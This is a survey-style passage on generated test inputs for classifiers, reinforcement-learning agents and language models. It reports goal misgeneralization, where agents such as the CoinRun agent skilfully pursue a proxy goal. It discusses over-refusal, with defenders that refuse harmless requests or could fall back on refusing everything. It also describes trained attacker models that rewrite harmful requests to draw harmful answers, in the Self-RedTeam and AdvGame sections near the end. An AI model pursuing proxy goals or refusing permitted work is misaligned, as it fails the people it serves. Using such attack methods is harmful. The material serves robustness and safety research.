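### Steering a generator to keep the class

Designers can also try to preserve the label while the image is being made. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, do this with a method called RiskyDiff. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers, so that an image and a matching description get similar lists. The diffusion model receives CLIP's list for the class name and another list typical of images from that class. A small network first discards image lists that are unlikely to lead to errors. At each step of generation, RiskyDiff then moves the image in the direction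 that raises

$$S=L\big(f(\hat x),y\big)+\lambda\,h(\hat x)\cdot t_y$$

where x̂ is a rough estimate of the finished image, h(x̂) is CLIP's list for it and t_y is the list for the class name. The first term rewards errors by the classifier f. The second rewards conformity, the match between the image and its intended class, and λ sets its weight.

On NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied surroundings, a ResNet-50 misclassified 41.3% of the images generated without the conformity term and 15.9% of those generated with the term weighted at λ = 0.1. A strong conformity term also makes pictures more typical of their class and therefore easier to classify, so the 25-point difference can't all be attributed to mislabelled images. Yu and colleagues chose λ = 0.0001, which lowered the error rate only to 40.2%. How hard the method pushes for errors seems to matter more. Doubling that push raised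 the error rate to 58.8%, and beyond that point the researchers found many more images that no longer looked like their class.

No independent people rated RiskyDiff's images. Apart from the researchers' own inspection, their main evidence that the images match their labels is that the images are useful for training, since mislabelled images should harm a classifier. Retraining ResNet-50 with RiskyDiff's images raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.4% to 79.7%. But images from the same diffusion model, generated without steering it towards errors, raised accuracy to 79.4%, so this is weak evidence about the risky images. The difference was larger on NICO++, where accuracy in familiar surroundings rose from 82.9% to 85.1% with RiskyDiff's images and to 83.3% with the ordinary ones. Images from an earlier method, AdvDiff, lowered it to 80.1%.

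Results from other classifiers are more informative. If an image no longer shows its intended class, every accurate classifier should give it a different label. Three other networks made errors on only 6% to 13% of the NICO++ images that RiskyDiff had generated against ResNet-50, so most of ResNet-50's errors there were probably real. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method, AdvDiffuser, for losing the class, but its error rates of 8% to 10% suggest that it kept the class about as well as RiskyDiff did. On ImageNet, the other networks got around 40% of RiskyDiff's images wrong. That could mean that the images are hard for every network or that many have lost their class, and people would have to check the images to determine which.

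### Right answers, and doubt about the wrong ones

Once the labels are correct, a tester can measure how well the model handles the inputs. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, uses "graceful degradation" to mean keeping the loss of performance as small as possible as inputs move away from the training distribution. A model can do this by staying correct on inputs further from that distribution, by giving a coarser answer, such as "speed limit" without the number, or by signalling uncertainty, which accuracy alone does not measure.

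Selective accuracy does. The system answers only when the uncertainty score u is at or below a threshold t, and passes all other inputs to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage}(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[u_i\le t],\qquad \text{risk}(t)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1[u_i\le t]\,\mathbf 1[\text{answer } i \text{ is wrong}]}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[u_i\le t]}$$

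Selective accuracy is one minus this risk. Lowering the threshold step by step and plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

Suppose two models each label ten generated signs and get six right. When each model's answers are ranked from least to most uncertain, model A's errors are in 6th, 8th, 9th and 10th place, and model B's are in 2nd, 5th, 7th and 10th.

| Coverage | Risk, model A | Risk, model B |
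|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 14% | 43% |
| 50% | 0% | 40% |

If a person can check half of the signs, model A makes no errors on the rest and model B gets two in five of them wrong. The AUROC can also summarise this if it compares wrong answers with right ones instead of OOD inputs with normal ones. There are 24 ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer is the more uncertain in 23 of these pairs for model A and 14 for model B, so the AUROCs are 0.96 and 0.58.

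Unchecked labels would also spoil this measurement. If the generator has turned a 30 into an 80 and the model confidently answers 80, the test counts that correct answer as a confident error, which makes a good uncertainty score look bad.

A good ranking is also not enough for safe use, because the designers have to choose the threshold in advance, usually from ordinary images. If all ten of model A's scores fall below it, the system gives an answer for every sign and makes four errors, despite an AUROC of 0.96. The scores must also rise overall when accuracy falls.

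### Does doubt grow as accuracy falls?

Recent evidence on this comes from shifts that researchers set by hand or found in existing data, not from trained generators. A generator trained to produce confident errors would probably give worse results.

Medical images provide a real version of models A and B. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) studied networks that mark blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The Dice score measures how well the marked area matches the true one, as twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. Two ways of estimating uncertainty had nearly the same Dice score, 0.763 for dropout and 0.768 for averaging predictions over flipped and rotated copies of the image. But the AUROC for finding wrongly marked pixels was 0.722 for dropout and 0.881 for flips and rotations. Removing the 10% most uncertain pixels raised the Dice score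 to 0.778 for dropout and 0.849 for flips and rotations.

Maganti also degraded the photographs with noise and blur, and at the stronger of two levels reduced their resolution as well:

| Shift | Dice | Uncertainty AUROC | Reduction in error rate from deferring uncertain pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

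The paper compares a 75% fall in Dice with a 14% fall in AUROC and concludes that uncertainty degrades more slowly. That comparison makes the uncertainty look more robust than it is, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Measured from 0.5, the AUROC fell by about 42%. The whole drop had already occurred under the mild shift, when the network was still finding many of the vessels. Milder, natural changes did less harm. On retinal photographs from two other collections, Dice fell from 0.791 to about 0.73, while AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835.

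The deferral rule in the last column sends a fixed share of each image's pixels to a person, so the person checks no more than that share even when the whole image is unreliable and uncertainty rises sharply. Maganti recommends flagging whole images once the AUROC drops below about 0.70, but measuring the AUROC requires some correctly labelled examples from the new conditions.

Uncertainty can also rise when accuracy doesn't fall. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks to recognise ten classes of target in simulated radar images with heavy random noise added. Their OOD detector measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest reference image, and its threshold flags about 1% of images like those in training. The table gives the range over the four networks they examined closely.

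| Test images | Flagged as OOD | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar, similar viewing angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real radar, much higher viewing angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones at similar angles, yet the networks were more accurate on the clean images. At the higher angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate.

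Among real images at similar angles, the scores did help somewhat in predicting accuracy. Rejecting the flagged images would have kept 70% of the set and raised one network's accuracy from 69.0% to 76.3%. On the clean simulated images, the same rule would have kept only 34% and raised accuracy only from 98.4% to 98.9%. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is a poor stand-in for accuracy. It measures how unfamiliar an image is, and these networks were accurate on some kinds of unfamiliar images.

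Other scores have the opposite problem and barely change as inputs get worse. A credal predictor gives a range of probabilities for each class instead of a single number, for example 0.5 to 0.9 for "30", and the ranges should widen when the model has little evidence. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) tested several such predictors on microscope images of blood cells with increasingly severe corruptions. Accuracy fell considerably, but the ranges from the existing methods widened only slightly. Most of those methods derive their ranges from disagreement among models trained on the same data, and such models can all make the same mistake.

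The researchers' own method, CreWare, bases the width on how many similar training images there are. It compares the features of a new image x with those of every training image, and gives each training image a weight between 0 and 1 that is higher the closer it is. The weights add up to the total evidence e(x), and the share belonging to each class gives the estimate p̂. The method then accepts every set of probabilities p that satisfies

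$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\le\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e(x)}$$

where α sets how plausible p has to be. Suppose there are two classes, p̂ is (0.9, 0.1) and α is 0.95. With total evidence of 10, the probability of the first class can lie between about 0.87 and 0.93. With evidence of 0.1, it can be anywhere from about 0.42 to almost 1.

CreWare's ranges widened substantially as the corruptions became more severe, so they tracked the fall in accuracy much better. But CreWare, like the radar detector, relies on distance from the training images. Such a score suits the blood-cell images, which became harder to classify as they became less familiar. Less familiar clean radar images were not necessarily harder to classify, and wide ranges there would have sent a person hundreds of correct answers.

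## When an agent fails in generated situations, does it lose its skill or pursue the wrong goal?

An agent is a program that takes a series of actions, each of which can change the situation it faces next. An agent that goes wrong keeps acting, unlike a classifier, which makes a single mistake when it misreads a sign. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number the designers attach to outcomes they want. Suppose a delivery robot moves to a warehouse unlike the one it trained in. It might bump into a shelf and get stuck, or it might steer round every shelf but leave the parcels at the wrong door.

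Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, would call getting stuck a benign failure and delivering to the wrong door a malign one. A failure is benign if the agent becomes incompetent in an unfamiliar situation, and malign if it stays competent but works towards a goal its designers did not intend. A benign failure can still hurt someone, for example if the robot falls over, but a malign failure can get worse as the agent becomes more skilful.

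### Does skill disappear along with the right goal?

Christiano argued that a model trained by gradient descent can only act intelligently through machinery that was already at work on the training data. A malign failure would have to reuse that machinery under new conditions. A forum question, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, restated this as the "Aligned or Benign Conjecture", which holds that if an agent trained with a correct loss function is too far from its training data to be aligned, it is also too far from that data to act intelligently. If that were true, a generator of unfamiliar situations could expose incompetence but never an agent skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

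Christiano replied that he definitely did not believe the conjecture. He thinks any working machinery must also operate during training, so researchers have some hope of finding it by inspecting the model. But he sees no reason why the machinery should aim at the same goal in a new situation, or at any goal related to the loss function. The conjecture's author also saw that it could fail when a situation is new to the agent as a whole but familiar to some of its parts. For example, the robot may steer well in any warehouse with shelves but choose the correct door only when it is on the left, as it always was in training.

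### Agents that ran past the coin

Experiments also count against the conjecture. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on small video games and then changed one feature of the levels. In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

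This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. The different goal is a proxy that went together with the intended goal during training, though not necessarily perfectly. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting keys was nearly always useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them.

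A third game shows that the intended goal may be unclear. The agent trained on mazes where the target was a yellow line, and was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure if the designers cared about shape but not if they cared about colour, and the training levels are consistent with both goals.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to distinguish the two kinds of failure. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the agent's sequence of states and actions:

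$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the trajectory if the agent is pursuing some goal R, averaged over a list of possible goals with prior weights η. The second is its probability if the agent is a "device" d, which follows a fixed rule without optimising anything. An agent that earns little reward has a goal problem if the first probability is larger and a skill problem if the second is. The researchers calculated both in a simple grid world, where a smaller negative logarithm means a better explanation:

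| Behaviour in the test | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after its starting point moves | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly identifies the agent that got stuck. But it needs a list of possible goals, and the calculations quickly become intractable in larger environments, so the researchers had to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour in the video games.

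That inference can be difficult. The CoinRun agent could have learned to move right or to move to the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it reached the wall, which supports "move right". But the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have led to the wrong answer.

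*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also requires that the model be able to achieve the intended goal in the test situation. If the coin sat on a ledge the agent had never learned to reach, missing it would not show that the agent had the wrong goal. The choice of remedy depends on this distinction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. Improving the first normally reduces incompetence, but if the second is biased, the agent will get better at pursuing the wrong goal.

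An OOD detector may be little help here. In the forum discussion, one participant proposed shutting a robot down whenever an autoencoder compresses its camera image poorly. Another objected that the image of a new machine on a factory floor might compress well enough to pass as familiar, and the machine could still lead the robot to pursue the wrong goal. The moved coin is similar because every object on the screen is familiar and only the arrangement is new.

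### Generators that build levels

The agent missed the coin much less often in the test when 2% of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins. Langosco and colleagues knew which feature to vary, but a designer who doesn't know could train a generator to look for levels that would help.

For an agent, the generator produces a whole level, such as a maze with its walls, start and goal. The simplest adversary minimises the agent's reward. Like an image generator without a budget, it can succeed in a useless way, by walling off the goal so that any agent gets zero reward and learns nothing. Limiting the number of walls would not help much, since a few well-placed walls can seal off a goal.

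A better adversary maximises regret, the gap between what the best possible policy would earn in a level and what the agent's policy earns:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, θ is the level, and V is the average total reward, with later rewards counting for less. In a sealed maze, even the best possible policy gets no reward, so the regret is zero. The subtraction matters here, unlike in the regret-based method for transforming outliers, because the best achievable reward differs from level to level.

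The best achievable reward is usually unknown. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) estimates it with a second agent. The paper's method, PAIRED, trains three networks: a generator, a protagonist (the agent the designers want to train) and an antagonist. Both agents play each generated level several times, and the estimate is the antagonist's best result minus the protagonist's average. The generator and the antagonist train to raise this difference, and the protagonist trains to lower it.

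Suppose the generator can choose among three mazes:

| | Sealed goal | Short detour | Long maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Antagonist's best run | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Protagonist's average | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| True regret | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| PAIRED's estimate | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A generator that minimises the protagonist's reward picks the sealed goal. One that maximises true regret would pick the long maze. PAIRED picks the short detour because the antagonist can't yet solve the long maze either.

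This error can be useful because it makes the levels get harder as the agents improve. The protagonist trains on the short detour until it also earns 0.8 there and the estimate falls to zero. If the antagonist has by then learned to earn 0.4 in the long maze, the estimate there is 0.3 and the generator starts building that maze instead. But if the antagonist never learns the long maze, the generator gets no reward for building it, and the protagonist's weakness there goes undetected.

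Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on hand-designed mazes. In the Labyrinth maze, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after training against a reward-minimising generator and 0% after training on random levels. In a harder maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. They also trained a simulated hopping robot against generators that pushed on its joints. Once they removed the limit on how hard the generators could push, the reward-minimising generator drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's generator kept the task feasible.

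Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and antagonist jointly play a best response to the protagonist. As with image generators, training may never reach an equilibrium.

### When most levels cannot tell two goals apart

Dennis and colleagues wanted more capable agents. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) ask whether the same approach also gives agents the right goal. Their main example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner.

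They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\tilde V(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V(\pi;\theta)$$

where Ṽ is the average total reward under the proxy. Levels with the cheese in the corner are like this, so training on them can't discourage a mouse that just heads for the corner. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible result for the intended goal. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the goals. A fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, and a larger fraction β of the levels in use. The dangerous case is α near 0 and β near 1.

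Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so both of the paper's main theorems concern policies within some tolerance ε of the optimum. Theorem 1 covers ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Under this theorem, if α ≤ ε, some policy is within ε of the best training result but perfectly pursues the proxy in use, where it falls more than βC short of the best. Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01), every level in use is distinguishing (β = 1), ε = 0.02 and C = 0.8. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is within the tolerance, but more than 0.8 in use.

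Theorem 2 is about policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible. Such a policy falls at most ε short of the best result on any mix of the available levels, whatever β is:

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{use}})-\varepsilon$$

where Λ_use is the mix of levels in use. The proof is short. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single ideal policy could do the best thing in each level and have zero regret everywhere. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has regret of at most ε on any mix. The corner-seeking mouse fails this condition, because an adversary can show it only levels with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret is above 0.8.

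Theorem 1 shows only that the bad policy is possible. Whether ordinary training finds it depends on which goal is easier to learn. Theorem 2 gives a guarantee, but a weaker one when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two levels look identical but need opposite first moves, so no policy can get its regret on the pair below 0.5. The guarantee then allows a policy to have regret of 0.5 in other levels too, because this doesn't raise its worst case.

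### The cheese experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on a 13×13 grid: the corner maze, a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, and a version of the keys and chests game. They varied the share of distinguishing training levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training drew levels at random from the mix. Two regret-based methods, PLR⊥ and ACCEL, stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained on those. PLR⊥ could store only levels it had drawn from the mix. ACCEL also copied stored levels and changed their walls and starting positions, without moving the cheese into or out of the corner.

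In the corner maze, ordinary training produced a mouse that reliably went to the cheese only when about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing levels. Every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some with even fewer. As Theorem 2 would suggest, the adversaries selected distinguishing levels far more often than they appeared in the original mix. The researchers also checked that the failures came from pursuing the wrong goal. The failing mice still did well when the cheese was in the corner, and they still reached the corner when it was elsewhere.

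Extra computing time doesn't seem to explain the difference. The regret-based methods took about twice as long in the mazes because they also play levels just to estimate regret. But when the researchers extended ordinary training in the dish maze from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, it helped only a little. When distinguishing levels were very rare, ordinary training still did worse than most regret-based methods did at 200 million steps.

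The dish maze also favoured the proxy, because the mouse's input described the dish six times and the cheese only once to make the dish easier to learn about. When the input described the dish only once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. The 1% and 10% thresholds are therefore specific to these games and could be quite different elsewhere.

Reward-minimising adversaries failed completely in a separate test. In the corner maze, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels they stored for most training mixes, compared with 18% of newly generated corner levels. The resulting agents performed badly even in ordinary levels.

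### Where minimising regret failed

The regret-based methods had trouble when distinguishing levels were extremely rare or when they estimated regret badly. PLR⊥ can't store a level it has never drawn. Even successful agents sometimes failed to reach the cheese when it was in particular positions.

The practical estimator of regret is the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level minus its current average. It works poorly in keys and chests, where the agent rarely finds a good order of collection by luck when there are few chests. Suppose the best possible reward in a level is 2.5, the agent's best so far is 1.0 and its current average is 0.9. The estimated regret is 0.1, but the true regret is 1.6, so the adversary discards a level that would have been very useful. With this estimator, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Copying levels probably hurt it, because this multiplied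 the levels the estimator had wrongly favoured.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an oracle that calculated the best possible result with a graph algorithm. ACCEL with the oracle prevented goal misgeneralization in all three games whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero. This is strong evidence that the difficulty lies in estimating regret, but an oracle is available only for games simple enough to solve. The researchers hope that more capable AI systems will also make better adversaries. Their results suggest that this depends on good regret estimates, since the more flexible adversary did worse when its estimates were biased.

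The approach assumes that the generator can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward in those levels is correct. ACCEL succeeded even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix, but only when its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. So the designers didn't have to know that the mouse would learn to go to the corner, but they did have to allow for the cheese's position to vary. If they had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, assuming the cheese would always be there, searching for high-regret levels would only have strengthened the wrong goal. Designers are probably most likely to make such mistakes in rare situations they haven't thought about.

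### Opponents as generators

The generator can also be another trained agent whose behaviour creates unusual situations. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against fixed agents that controlled simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. After less than 3% as much training as the runner had received, the adversarial blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

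The adversary won by affecting what the runner observed. When the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value, the runner beat the adversary in 99% of games. Unusual behavior by an opponent was not enough to make the runner fall. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, although the random ones produced activations in the runner's network almost as unusual as the adversary's. An uncertainty score based on unusual activations would therefore have flagged both the adversary and the random blockers, even though the runner rarely lost to the random ones.

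The runner's failure is benign in Christiano's sense, since it lost the ability to run and did not switch to another goal. A much stronger agent can fail in a similar way. The program KataGo is far better than any human at Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that beat KataGo in over 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting one weakness and not by playing well in general.

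### What retraining achieved

Retraining an agent usually protected it against the adversary it had trained with, but not against a new one. Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against its adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the original had, though it had to trip the runner up instead of confusing it. A runner that trained only against the adversary also lost its skill against normal blockers.

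More encouragingly, *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that retraining agents against its adversaries also made them substantially more resilient to adversaries produced by other algorithms. The runner's case shows why a new adversary trained against the retrained agent is a harder test.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, ran that test on three defences for Go programs. The first was KataGo's own, which starts a small share of its practice games from positions that people set up to show the ring attack. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against the defended programs. "Visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

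| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |

The adversary in the first row found a new trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. The others used variants of the ring attack. The 81% adversary needed less than 5% of the computation that the defended program had used. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program practises only against an opponent that makes the same misjudgements.

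The program from the nine rounds beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, and it was harder for new ones to beat when it searched more. But it seems to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring instead of the general danger, which human players pick up easily.

The nine rounds also show how a weak adversary can make a program look robust. Three of the adversaries did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against. The last adversary, which trained for longer, beat those versions too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier three had got stuck in local optima, as noise generators can.

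## Does the method work for language models?

An image generator can darken a pixel by 1% and see how the classifier's loss changes. Text can't be changed in such small steps because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. No token lies 1% of the way from "open" to "closed". A program can use calculus to pick a promising token swap, but it has to make the whole swap and run the model again to find out whether the loss rose.

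The distance between two texts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Adding "not" to a page of instructions changes one token but can reverse the correct answer, while rewording every sentence may leave it the same. Because the model's answers are text, a person or another model has to judge them.

Out-of-distribution inputs are also harder to define for language models. A traffic-sign classifier has never trained on pictures of cats, but the training data of a model trained on much of the internet covers nearly every topic. It is probably more useful to define these inputs relative to the model's safety training, in which developers fine-tune it to refuse harmful requests. The model can interpret an oddly worded request correctly even when the request is unlike anything in that training. If it then complies with a harmful request, it fails without losing its skill, so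 the failure is closer to Christiano's malign kind than to his benign kind.

### People as the generator

An early attempt used people to search for failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a story-writing system that never describes a character being injured. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence excerpt, and a classifier rejected any continuation that it scored as likely to contain an injury.

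Hired contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. The contractors then wrote more using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They kept the training set at 166,210 examples by removing an ordinary example for each adversarial one they added.

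The average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Doubling the time is a modest gain when a single failure is supposed to be unacceptable. Getting from 13 minutes to about nine days of continuous work would take ten doublings, and later doublings may well be harder.

Random testing could hardly have detected any of this. Each classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a set of 100,033 ordinary examples. Finding one failure by chance would therefore take tens of thousands of labelled examples, while a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes to find one.

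The remaining failures were milder. The worst in a sample from the original classifier involved a character losing a hand, and the worst from the final one only implied that someone's father had died. However, one researcher rated just ten examples per classifier. Also, when members of the team used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors did.

In this task, the classifier could also reject about a quarter of harmless continuations without a noticeable loss of quality, because the system generated a replacement. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to do the contractors' job but did not succeed.

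### Training a model to write the attacks

By 2025, trained attackers worked much better. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdvGame, which trains two separate models. In both, the attacker rewrites a seed request, the defender answers, and a judge model scores the result. The seeds include both harmful and harmless requests, because a defender given only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

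AdvGame's attacker ρ is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(c,s,x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\rho(x\mid c,s)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c,s)}\Big]$$

where s is the seed, c records whether it is harmful, x is the rewritten request, y is the defender's answer and R is the reward. The reference model ρ_ref is a language model that stays fixed. The second term does the work of a perturbation budget. For a given seed, its average splits into two parts:

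$$\beta\,H(\rho)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\log\rho_{\text{ref}}(x)\big]$$

The entropy H rewards diversity, and the other part rewards fluency, meaning text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and the attacker always writes the same ten-token request. If the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.3, the penalty is 1.2. For ten tokens of gibberish with a probability of 0.001 each, it is 6.9. If the attacker instead chooses evenly among 100 requests as fluent as the first, the entropy term lowers the penalty by 0.46. Like the entropy term for image perturbations, it discourages collapse onto a single attack.

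A fluent rewrite can still change the meaning of a request. If the attacker turned a harmful request into a harmless one, a helpful answer would wrongly count as a failure. The same error would occur if a generator turned a 30 sign into an 80 and a classifier was marked wrong for reading it as 80. AdvGame therefore uses the judge to rule out unfaithful rewrites, and Self-RedTeam penalises them.

The methods differ in what they reward. Self-RedTeam's main reward is zero-sum, so the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker can win such a game too easily, by getting the defender to produce gibberish. In AdvGame, the attacker instead wins when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

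Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe if its zero-sum game with the attacker reaches equilibrium. The defender scores −1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a refusal, and at least 0 for a safe answer. If some prompt drew a harmful answer, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender's score at −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium. This result covers prompts the attacker never tried, but "safe" means safe according to the judge, and training may never reach an equilibrium. The training also penalises refusals of harmless requests, so the defender can no longer fall back on refusing everything. The proof then works only if some defender can refuse every harmful request and safely answer every harmless one.

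Training the defender along with the attacker kept the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

The table gives results from Paulus and colleagues, who ran both methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. All figures are percentages. The first three rows show how often attacks drew harmful answers, so lower is better.

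| | Qwen: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks prepared for other models | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| New attacks, readable text | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| New attacks, unreadable text | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
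| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |

AdvGame gave far better protection against readable attacks, but the two methods were about equal against unreadable ones. The fluency term discourages AdvGame's attacker from producing unreadable text, so the defender trains on little of it. Paulus and colleagues chose this limit deliberately and suggest filtering out such text by other means.

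AdvGame preserved general knowledge, but its Llama model refused 30% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of "slightly decreased compliance". On another set of harmless requests, it answered slightly more requests than the original model. The figures for Self-RedTeam on Llama come from a rerun with its public code. Liu and colleagues' own version of Self-RedTeam answered 93.6% of requests from the same collection.

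Self-RedTeam also needed ordinary examples in its training to preserve the quality of everyday answers. With self-play alone, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate in a comparison of such answers fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding the ordinary examples raised it to 38.1% but made the model somewhat easier to attack.

Even in AdvGame, training the adversary accounted for a minority of the gain. Before training, the Qwen model gave harmful answers to 69.6% of one set of attacks. Training it against an attacker that had learned only the output format lowered this to 16.6%, and training the attacker as well lowered it to 8.5%. Other training choices had larger effects. The rate was 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing pairs, and 49.5% when the training text came from the latest models instead of from versions that used a running average of their weights.

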